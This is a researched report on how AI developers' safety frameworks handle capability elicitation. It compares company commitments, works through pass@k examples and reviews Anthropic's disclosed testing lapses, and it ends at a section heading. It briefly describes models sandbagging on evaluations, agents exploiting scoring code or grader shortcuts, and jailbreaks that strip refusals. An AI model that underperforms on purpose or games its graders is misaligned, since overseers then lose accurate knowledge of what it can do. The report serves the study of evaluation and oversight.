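# Capability elicitation in AI safety frameworks: what developers promise and what they deliver

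## What is capability elicitation, and why does a threshold test depend on it?

Capability elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to show the most it can do on a test. A model often fails at a task that it can do with a better prompt, software tools or more time, so testers must search for the right conditions to find its limits. This work matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, because AI developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

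Developers explain this use of tests in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a model becomes too capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and seven included some promise about elicitation.

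### From threat model to safeguards

A framework starts from a threat model, a plausible route from an AI system to serious harm. For example, a developer might worry that a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known pathogen they lack the expertise to make alone. The developer sets a capability threshold at the level of ability that would make this harm possible, which here means the ability to give such a person significant help. Nobody can safely or legally test that directly, so testers choose proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that require similar skills.

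The proxies vary in cost and realism. The industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes a quick method in which developers compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they have already judged safe. A more targeted test covers a bottleneck, a step that experts think holds novices back, such as carrying out laboratory protocols. In the most realistic test, novices work through a simulation of the whole sequence, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates.

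The developer then decides whether to deploy the model. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one but Anthropic had put stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need even stronger ones. Such safeguards include protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) and measures against misuse by customers. A finding of "below the threshold" therefore spares a developer extra work, which is one reason to look hard at how the developer reached it.

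### Why a low score needs effort behind it

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies a usually unstated assumption that if testers cannot get a model to do well on the proxy tasks, the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. A high score is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks one. A tester who records the conditions needs only one successful method to show that a model can break into a particular test network. To conclude that the model cannot do it, the tester has to claim that every method a realistic attacker or user might try would also fail. No test covers all of those methods, so the claim depends on how closely the methods tested match the ones those people would try. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, describes a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions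 as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

A developer's conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability is a rule-out claim. Researchers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) call the reasoning behind it an inability argument, and Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on it. Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what the argument needs:

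- A team of mock attackers has found the routes by which users or the AI system could cause unacceptable harm, and is about as good at finding them as real users and the system would be.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those routes.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training, on those very tasks.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant ability.
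- The model stays incapable while it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.

If any of these is false, the conclusion does not follow. For instance, even thorough elicitation is of little use if the test is a bad proxy because an attacker can cause the same harm without the skill being tested. The third and fourth conditions are about elicitation itself. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these two for misuse by people, but see no current way to do so for harm that an AI system might cause on its own. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) was more pessimistic about testing in general, judging current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

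High scores can mislead too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes how an agent can earn an undeserved score by finding the answers, exploiting the scoring code or taking a shortcut that satisfies the grader. Testers can usually look for this by reading the record of the run, but the record of a failed run won't show a method that nobody tried. A false alarm leads to safeguards that the model did not need, while a miss leads to the release of a dangerous model without safeguards.

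### The techniques, and the error each one prevents

**Removing refusals.** Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score zero on a virology test it could have passed. Someone who stole the weights could undo this safety training with a little fine-tuning, and an ordinary user might get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the safeguards. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without safety refusals.

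Testers can also fine-tune the model on worked examples of the kind of task in the test. A model may have the knowledge it needs but use its tools clumsily, and fine-tuning prevents testers from mistaking this lack of practice for a lack of ability. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), fine-tuning also gives some protection against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It can still fail to reveal everything a model can do, because the examples may teach an approach that does not suit the model, and a state-backed attacker may have better training data than the testers.

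Some failures occur because a model misunderstands its situation. METR's guidelines for capability elicitation (2024) give examples: a model wrongly insists that it has no internet access, does part of a task and suggests that somebody else finish it, or gives up with most of its budget unused. A tester can correct much of this by stating in the prompt which tools are available and asking the model to plan and break the task into parts.

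**Tools and scaffolding.** A language model can only produce text unless it is connected to tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser, which let it act and see the results. Scaffolding is the software that connects the model to these tools, stores notes when a long task exceeds the model's memory, and prompts it through repeated steps so that it can work as an agent. Without tools and scaffolding, a model may fail a task it could otherwise do, and testers may wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. Faulty scaffolding can lead to the same mistake, for example when a bug cuts off part of the task instructions before the model receives them.

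**Repeated attempts.** A model's output is partly random, so a single failure may be bad luck. Testers can run the same task several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds, or generate several answers and choose the best. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this second method in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, along with set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

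**More inference compute.** Inference compute is the computing power a model may use while it works, which testers often count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Testers cap it to control costs, and a run that reaches the cap counts as a failure even if the model was making progress. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one anonymised model reached the token cap on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. It is hard to tell whether the model lacked the ability to do those tasks or only needed more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that if a score is still rising at the cap, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

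A tester can spend extra compute on one long run or on several short attempts. A long run gives an agent time to find and fix its mistakes, while a new attempt lets it escape a bad start. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a computer system. A tester who runs only short attempts, however many, may therefore miss an ability that needs a long run.

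Some failures will remain after all of this, and testers have to decide which ones show a real lack of ability. METR's guidelines recommend that they do the elicitation on a set of practice tasks and keep a separate set for the final score. If a failure on the final set is one with an easy, general fix, such as a refusal or a software bug, they repair it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, they make a serious effort to improve its reasoning on the practice tasks and then accept any failures that remain. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation in this way. In its *autonomy evals guide*, it hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month.

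### Which version of the model?

Good technique helps less if testers apply it to the wrong version of the model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An early checkpoint may do badly because it has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools. A near-final one is a much better guide, though later training can still add abilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the released model or something very close to it. Some developers are trying to test a nearby checkpoint and then use automated measurements to confirm that little has changed, but the Forum considered those methods unreliable as of April 2025.

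AISI received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to solve both of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) from end to end. An evaluator with only the older checkpoint would have reported a different result under the same product name.

The released version does not always perform best in a test, since its safety training may hide capabilities that an earlier or less restricted version would show. METR advises using whichever version performs best. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested several checkpoints with safety training, several helpful-only checkpoints and the final release candidate. Early tests are useful because they give a developer time to prepare safeguards and because some dangers, such as theft of the weights,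 exist before release. But they cannot replace a test of the model that customers will get.

### A worked example: one model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 10% of the time, and the developer's alarm goes off at a 50% success rate. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of failing *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is what remains:

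pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.1 and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Result against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Below |
| 5 | 41% | Below |
| 6 | 47% | Below |
| 7 | 52% | Above |
| 10 | 65% | Above |
| 20 | 88% | Above |

The model is the same in every row, but the verdict changes at the seventh attempt. A report that gives the score without the number of attempts therefore omits what determines the verdict. Even a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts crosses the threshold if it is given 69 of them.

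The formula assumes that attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. If every attempt fails because the scaffolding lacks a necessary tool, ten attempts are no better than one. The formula also applies to one task at a time, so *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) computes pass@k for each problem before averaging. For example, suppose a model averages 10% on a test of 100 tasks. Ten attempts at each task raise its score to about 65% if it has a 10% chance on every task, but the score stays at 10% if it always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the other ninety.

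Testers do not know *p* and have to estimate it. Putting the measured success rate straight into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, as Chen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Their alternative takes *n* attempts with *c* successes and calculates the chance that a random selection of *k* of those attempts includes at least one success:

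pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With two successes in twenty attempts, the simple formula gives a pass@10 of 65%, while this one gives 76%. The simple formula's error is dangerous for a rule-out claim because it understates the model's capability.

The right value of *k* depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again, so pass@10, which counts any success in ten attempts, is a fair measure. A novice who receives ten different laboratory protocols, only one of them correct, may have no way to tell which one it is, and in that case pass@10 overstates how much the model helps.

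### How much effort is enough?

Developers and researchers use three different yardsticks, and a test can meet one of them while falling short of another.

One standard is to use the developer's best methods. *Safety case template for frontier AI* treats this state-of-the-art elicitation as the most demanding standard. Under it, testers keep trying new prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding until the gains tail off, and ideally stop only when they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of whether a model could cause harm on its own must come close to the true limit of its abilities, because there is no human attacker whose resources could set a lower standard.

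Another standard is what a realistic attacker could do. AISI considers an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, and the Frontier Model Forum ties sufficient effort to what the relevant adversaries would probably invest. This can justify a lighter test where the threat is an amateur, though perhaps not as light as it sounds, because raising a token budget takes money but no particular technical sophistication, as AISI noted of its own cyber-range tests. If the threat is a hostile state, the developer may be unable to reproduce what the attacker could do. A developer also has to show that its effort matches the attacker's, and a list of techniques does not show this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the technology company G42 50% on this point because its framework named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools without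 connecting them to what attackers would do.

The remaining yardstick includes improvements made after release. People keep finding better prompts and building better scaffolding for a model whose weights have not changed. OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A developer can allow for this by putting an expiry date on the test result or by using a safety buffer, a margin between the score that triggers an alarm and the level thought dangerous.

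In the example above, a developer that allows four attempts measures a success rate of 34%, below the 50% threshold. If better scaffolding later doubles the chance of success on each attempt to 20%, the same four attempts succeed 59% of the time. The 34% result would have triggered an alarm set at 30% before release. But the right size for the buffer depends on how much elicitation will improve, which the developer has to forecast when it runs the test.

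## What have developers promised, and how have the promises changed?

Anthropic and OpenAI have made the most detailed promises about elicitation, and both have dropped firm commitments since 2023. Most other developers promised less to begin with. When METR counted the frameworks that address elicitation, a developer only had to state an intention to test in a way that would not underestimate the model. In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 met that standard, while Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

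Magic and xAI had still set capability thresholds, and both relied heavily on benchmark scores. Magic, for example, planned to adopt a full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Such a trigger depends on elicitation as much as any other.

### What the seven frameworks promise

The table compares what the seven companies wrote about elicitation and the timing of tests, using the passages METR quoted in December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its text, so it has a second row for version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026. A dash means the company did not address the point.

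| Company | Refusals removed | Fine-tuning | Scaffolding and tools | Attacker's resources | Compute | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Yes | Basic fine-tuning as a minimum | Considers what a realistic attacker could gain | Extrapolates to realistic attackers | – | Any model notably more capable than the last one fully tested |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | – | – | – | – | – | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones, in reports every three to six months |
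| OpenAI, version 2 | Yes | Depends on access, with released weights as the example | Best available scaffolding | Full capability that the expected attacker could extract | Highest-capability settings | Release candidate, sometimes an earlier checkpoint |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | "Appropriate" scaffolding and other additions | – | – | First external release, and later versions with material gains |
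| Meta | – | – | Whatever a particular attacker might use | May consider money, computing power, materials and laboratories | Only as a limit on the attacker | A first checkpoint, with further tests if it does well |
| Microsoft | – | Yes, or prompting and scaffolding instead | Several agents, optimised prompts, the most useful tools | Extrapolates to the attackers in each threat model | – | During and after pre-training, before release, and at least every six months |
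| Amazon | – | – | – | – | – | New models during training and before release, deployed models before major updates |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Prompting and agent tools | – | – | Throughout the model's life, after a benchmark screen |

No company in the table commits to a number of attempts, a token budget or an amount of staff time. In the worked example above, the verdict changed at the seventh attempt, and a company could keep any of these promises while stopping at the sixth. OpenAI comes closest by promising to use the highest-capability settings, but it does not specify how many attempts or tokens this involves.

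Some of the promises are also weaker than they first appear. Microsoft promises either to fine-tune the model for the tested capability or to give it good prompts and scaffolding, so it could keep the promise without any fine-tuning. Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of what a model can do, as ambitious an aim as any in the table, but it lists no technique for finding them. Google DeepMind wants its tests to reflect "the capabilities of systems that will likely be produced with the model". That wording better describes a product that a company builds on the model than a version whose refusals an attacker has removed.

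Unlike the other developers, G42 says it may test a model built for Arabic or Hindi in that language. Testing only in English could miss abilities that such a model shows more readily in its main language.

Several companies also run a lighter test first and thoroughly test only the models that do well on it. Meta tests a first checkpoint and goes further only if the model performs well enough. Microsoft looks for "frontier capabilities" before it starts a deeper assessment. G42 compares its model's scores on open benchmarks with those of another developer's model that evaluators have already placed definitively below the threshold. If its own model scores lower, G42 presumes that it is below the threshold too.

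Screening saves a lot of work on models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. But if the first test elicits a model's capabilities poorly, the careful test may never happen. G42's method adds a further risk because it relies on the other developer's rule-out claim and the elicitation behind it.

### Anthropic: from fixed numbers to "significant effort"

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic counted an ability if the model already had it, or if post-training techniques such as fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompt engineering could bring it out for less than 1% of the total training cost.

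Under this rule, if a model cost $100 million to train, Anthropic would have counted any dangerous ability that someone could bring out for less than $1 million. The company reasoned that someone who stole a model could almost certainly undo its safety training within that budget, so it would not place a model at a lower level just because the model refused dangerous requests. The rule also covered every stage of training, including those before a model learned to refuse.

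The 1% figure defined which abilities counted. It did not require Anthropic to use that much compute on every test, although the company's later changelog describes the old rule as "using 1% of compute for elicitation". Anthropic promised to test with methods close to its best, and acknowledged that nobody could yet establish a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. Outsiders could still compare the effort Anthropic reported with a definite figure.

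Anthropic also promised to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability without any improvement in training methods, so a better algorithm counts as extra compute.

Because a model could become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. The alarm was meant to go off when a model still had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. To see how this works, put the dangerous level at 60 units, which puts the alarm at 10:

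- A model with 9 units passes the test, and training continues.
- The next test comes at four times that level, or 36 units. The alarm goes off, and the model is still well below 60.

Now suppose that the testers do a poor job of elicitation, and every model looks as though it had half its real effective compute:

- A model with 18 units looks like one with 9, so it passes.
- The next test comes at 72 units. The alarm goes off, but the model passed the dangerous level some time ago.

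In the worst case, a model just under the alarm level reaches almost 40 units by the next test, which leaves a margin of 60/40, or 1.5. Under-elicitation equivalent to more than a 1.5-fold difference in effective compute could use up the whole margin. The real tolerance was smaller, because Anthropic also wanted the buffer to let training continue while the tests ran.

Anthropic planned for the possibility that its elicitation would be too weak. If a deployed model proved able to pass the dangerous-capability tests, the company would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks in how existing customers used it. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to continue the service, investigate what had gone wrong and change the policy.

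In October 2024, Anthropic removed the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer in version 2 of its policy. It said in the policy's changelog that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer size with confidence. Anthropic also extended the three-month interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Anthropic (2026) admits that it had missed the three-month deadline.

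The replacement was a general standard. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to show that researchers could not get "sufficiently useful results" from the model on the relevant tasks, even with the resources of a realistic attacker. It would assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and would therefore test versions without safety training. At a minimum, it would do basic fine-tuning to help the model follow instructions, use tools and stop refusing.

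The basic fine-tuning that Anthropic set as its minimum was less than the safety-case researchers discussed earlier wanted. They wanted testers to fine-tune a model on the dangerous proxy tasks. Beyond its minimum, Anthropic promised to "consider" how much a realistic attacker might gain from fine-tuning, scaffolding and expert prompting.

Version 2 was stricter than its predecessor in one respect, though. Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. The case had to hold barring surprising advances in methods available to a moderately resourced group. Anthropic included this margin for expected advances because someone might steal a model in the months after testing, or improve it through the company's own fine-tuning products.

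The weak point was the timing of tests. The sixfold buffer had covered the growth that the fourfold interval allowed between tests. Version 2 kept the interval but replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much results would improve with further training and elicitation. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could order an earlier test but did not have to.

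Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3 in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort into investigating (for example, via capability evaluations) the case for risk". It also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with capability evaluations and their results for each model it covers.

Anthropic dropped the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer in 2024. Its current policy also has no minimum of basic fine-tuning, no promise to test without safety training, no requirement to match a realistic attacker, and no test at every fourfold rise in effective compute. It has no equivalent of the 2023 plan for under-elicitation. The policy mentions elicitation only in its changelog, in the description of the 2024 edits.

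Anthropic could still do all of these things, and the new wording is not evidence that it tests less. But "significant effort" is hard to check. An outsider who learned that Anthropic had skipped basic fine-tuning could call that a breach of version 2.2, but under version 3.4 would have to argue about whether the remaining work was significant.

Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite mostly concern other parts of the policy. The company used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers pause while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It has therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

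It comes closest to explaining the loss of detail about testing when it says that AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, but concedes that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like. In the changelog, it calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and gives no separate reason for removing the fine-tuning minimum.

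The rewrite also changed the consequences of a test result. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has also promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, so it gains less than it once did from finding that a model is too weak to help with known weapons. A rule-out claim still matters for other dangers. Anthropic expects that the first arguments about sabotage by AI systems may rely heavily on the limits of the models' capabilities.

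Anthropic has replaced the older detail with some outside review. An external reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic wants reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, and it asks them to comment on the quality of its analysis. They could criticise weak elicitation, but would have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, and the company has told those reviewers not to assess substantive outcomes.

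### OpenAI: fine-tuning becomes conditional

OpenAI's first promise was the firmest either company has made about fine-tuning. In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it would test both base models with tailored prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". A test for biological risk, for example, might use a model with extra training in biology. These versions would have no safeguards, because the company wanted to know the worst case. It would test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

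OpenAI replaced this text in April 2025 with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes tests that aim to approximate everything the expected attacker could extract from the model OpenAI plans to release. Testers use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. They should then adjust these measures to the access attackers will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

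OpenAI still accepts that stopping a model from refusing may require fine-tuning a separate version. But it now promises only in some cases to train a model to be *better* at the dangerous task, which was the purpose of the versions designed for a particular misuse. The "e.g." in its wording allows such training for models whose weights it keeps private, but doesn't require it.

In its changelog, OpenAI describes the new passage as adding "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" and says it will consider a range of techniques to approximate the high end of what attackers could achieve. OpenAI does not mention in any of the changelog's twelve entries that its general promise to fine-tune has become conditional. A later section covers whether OpenAI kept the original promise while it was in force.

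The argument for the new wording is that customers cannot train a model to be better at making weapons if OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning for that model. Testing a specially trained version would then measure a danger that the release does not create. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model or publishes the weights, it treats this as a significant change that can require a new assessment.

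This argument is weakest when it comes to theft. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them regardless of how OpenAI meant to release the model, which is why Anthropic's version 2 told testers to assume that theft was possible. OpenAI addresses theft by requiring strong security for any model that reaches its "High" threshold, but a capability test determines whether a model has reached it. If testers leave out fine-tuning and place a model below the threshold, the framework does not require the security that would keep a thief from fine-tuning it. A company that already protects a stronger model to that standard may well protect this one too, but the framework does not guarantee it.

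Leaving out fine-tuning also gives up the protection it offers against sandbagging. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says that if a model might be sandbagging, it could find an elicitation method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit in place of the measured score. This fallback is sensible, but it helps only if someone notices that the model may be underperforming.

Version 2 also contains OpenAI's statement, quoted earlier, that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound. The company promises to account for this uncertainty, watch for new techniques and reassess its tests when needed. It sets no margin and no expiry date for results, so the statement has no fixed effect on the verdict.

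OpenAI also divided its tests into two groups. Automated "scalable evaluations" run on every model that the framework covers, and each has a warning score, which signals that the model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" can include work by human experts, laboratory studies and outside evaluators. If no automated test reaches its warning score, the company's internal safety group may conclude that the model is below the threshold without a deep dive. OpenAI adopted this arrangement because it was releasing models more often. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, described the automated tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent, and noted that OpenAI did not discuss the details of its capability tests. The automated tests need good elicitation because falsely low scores may lead OpenAI to skip the deep dive.

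Version 2 also dropped the lower two of the beta's four risk levels, "Low" and "Medium", and kept only "High" and "Critical". OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no part in how it carried out the work. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that they could be called non-functional but argues that they helped people think about how capable different models were. A "Medium" rating also gave outsiders an early warning that a model had moved closer to the level that required safeguards. Without it, they learn less about how much room for error a test has left.

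OpenAI now also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union and which supplements the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI repeats the point about a lower bound there but does not mention fine-tuning in its account of risk assessment, although the EU's Code of Practice lists fine-tuning as one way to meet its standard.

The company also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. It took a similar approach under the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, when it announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This approach limits the harm from weak elicitation as long as the testers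 recognise that their evidence is inconclusive. They may not recognise this if poor elicitation produces a low score that looks like clear evidence of safety.

### Testing at intervals or testing the release candidate

The changes at both companies also reflect a choice about when to test. A developer can test each time a model has grown by a set amount or a set time has passed, and rely on a buffer to cover growth between tests. Or it can test the release candidate, the version it intends to give to customers, and base its decision on the result. Anthropic's first policy is the clearest example of testing at intervals. OpenAI's second framework relies mainly on testing the release candidate, though the company can choose an earlier checkpoint if it expects severe risks during development.

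Interval testing has the advantages of any early test, but testers have to work with unfinished models. Anthropic recognised this in 2023 and promised to fine-tune partly trained models before testing them. It thought models at higher safety levels might need the full fine-tuning process.

A release candidate has already had most of its training, so testers can measure its abilities more directly, without predicting how a later version will differ. But they would learn of a bad result just before the planned release, and even a good result gives them little evidence of what people will achieve with the model six months later.

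Each design can leave some models without a thorough test. Suppose Anthropic, under version 2.2, had finished a model four months after its last comprehensive assessment, with three times the effective compute of the model it tested then. The company could have released the new model without another comprehensive assessment, unless the officer in charge of the policy asked for one, because it had reached neither the fourfold nor the six-month trigger. A large enough buffer would make that reasonable, but version 2 no longer had a buffer of fixed size.

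OpenAI's second framework has a gap in its coverage of updates. It covers an incremental update if the update brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability, but OpenAI may not discover such an increase until it has tested the update. OpenAI also presumes that a model made by fine-tuning or compressing one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless the company has reason to believe that the new model is much more capable.

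Interval testing also depends on a good measure of growth. In 2023 Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through signs such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. That works for gains from a longer training run, but it may miss gains from better tools or from training a finished model to reason for longer. In version 2.2, Anthropic said that how to measure effective compute was an open research question. It counted improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation in calendar months because it had no better metric for them. OpenAI gave a related reason for revising its approach in 2025, that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training. A rule that requires a test whenever effective compute doubles could miss a model that improved in this way.

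Several companies combine the two designs. Microsoft screens models during pre-training and before release, then reviews them at least every six months to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind assesses the first public release of a model and later versions that are materially better, and may run automated tests on several candidates along the way. Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold, but makes no promise about elicitation.

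Anthropic's current policy also combines scheduled reports with analyses triggered by new releases, but it lacks the buffer that the company's earlier interval testing relied on. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report describes its models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. If Anthropic releases a model between reports, it must publish a separate risk analysis only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It has to make that judgement before it has the fuller analysis, and the policy does not specify how much elicitation the judgement should involve.

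## Where has Anthropic fallen short of its own policy?

Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's lapses comes from Anthropic itself. When it replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it listed four cases from the policy's first year in which its capability testing had not met the full letter of the rules.

| Promise in the 2023 policy | What Anthropic did | Its explanation | Its remedy |
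|---|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Finished the latest tests three days late | Its teams used the time to improve elicitation | A clearer definition of the interval, and an extension to six months |
| Use methods close to its best | Ran some tests without best-of-N sampling or chain-of-thought prompting | It had noted the gaps in an internal report and thought substantial under-elicitation unlikely | Systematic tracking of such gaps |
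| Aim for a sixfold safety buffer | Did not explicitly design the tests in one domain to establish the buffer | Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it used observations and rough predictions | A note about the problem in the new policy |
| Record policy changes before making them | Replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy | The rule was ambiguous, and the new tasks were a stronger test | A clearer rule, and a plan to settle ambiguities earlier |

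Chain-of-thought prompting means telling a model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N sampling means generating several answers and keeping the best one. Anthropic called both techniques basic.

### Was the risk minimal?

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. This is easy to accept for the late tests, because a three-day delay is about 3% of a three-month interval and finishing a thorough test late is better than rushing it to meet the deadline.

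Anthropic responded to a three-day lapse by doubling the interval between scheduled checks, though a short grace period would have covered the delay. The longer interval gives people outside the company twice as long to improve their prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning before the next check. Doubling it makes sense only if Anthropic's teams needed far more time than the old schedule allowed, and the company's complaint about rushed elicitation suggests that they did.

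The change of tasks is harder to judge from outside. The 2023 policy listed five autonomy tasks, including building a simple worm that spreads across a network and adding a hidden behaviour to an open-source language model. Anthropic expected these tasks to change substantially, but it had also promised to record any policy change, with its board's approval, before putting it into effect. Recording changes first helps to stop a company from choosing a new test after seeing how a model does on the old one. There is no sign that Anthropic chose its new tasks this way, but its disclosure did not compare the two sets, so readers have only its word that the new set was stronger.

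Running tests without basic techniques was the most serious of the four lapses. Anthropic did not name the tests, give their scores or estimate how much the techniques would have added. As the earlier worked example showed, repeated attempts can lift a low score above a threshold. Best-of-N sampling would usually raise scores less than that example suggests, because the tester needs a way to recognise the right answer. Even so, the risk was minimal only if the original scores were low enough to stay below the threshold after such gains. Anthropic's staff could check this in the internal report, but the public could not.

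Anthropic admitted to a missing buffer in only one domain, but its explanation, that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, probably applied to the others too. It was reassured that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but conceded that it might need quantitative predictions later.

Anthropic does not appear to have considered how the lapses might combine. Weak elicitation can use up even a full sixfold buffer, as described earlier. If the tests that lacked basic techniques were in the domain that lacked a properly designed buffer, each lapse would have made the other more dangerous. Anthropic did not disclose whether both lapses occurred in the same domain.

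Later results support its conclusion, at least for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* covers a stronger model, released in February 2025. When testing it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Anthropic used best-of-N sampling and let the model reason at length before answering. It still judged the model to be well below the level 3 threshold. If that judgment was right, the weaker models of 2024 were also below the threshold, regardless of what their testers had left out.

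However, the margin was shrinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a set of long virology tasks. Anthropic would have ruled out the level 3 capability below 50% and ruled it in above 80%, so the result was inconclusive. The company saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would need level 3 safeguards. With a model this close to the threshold, an elicitation gap that was harmless in 2024 could have changed the conclusion.

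### One success in ten, or an average?

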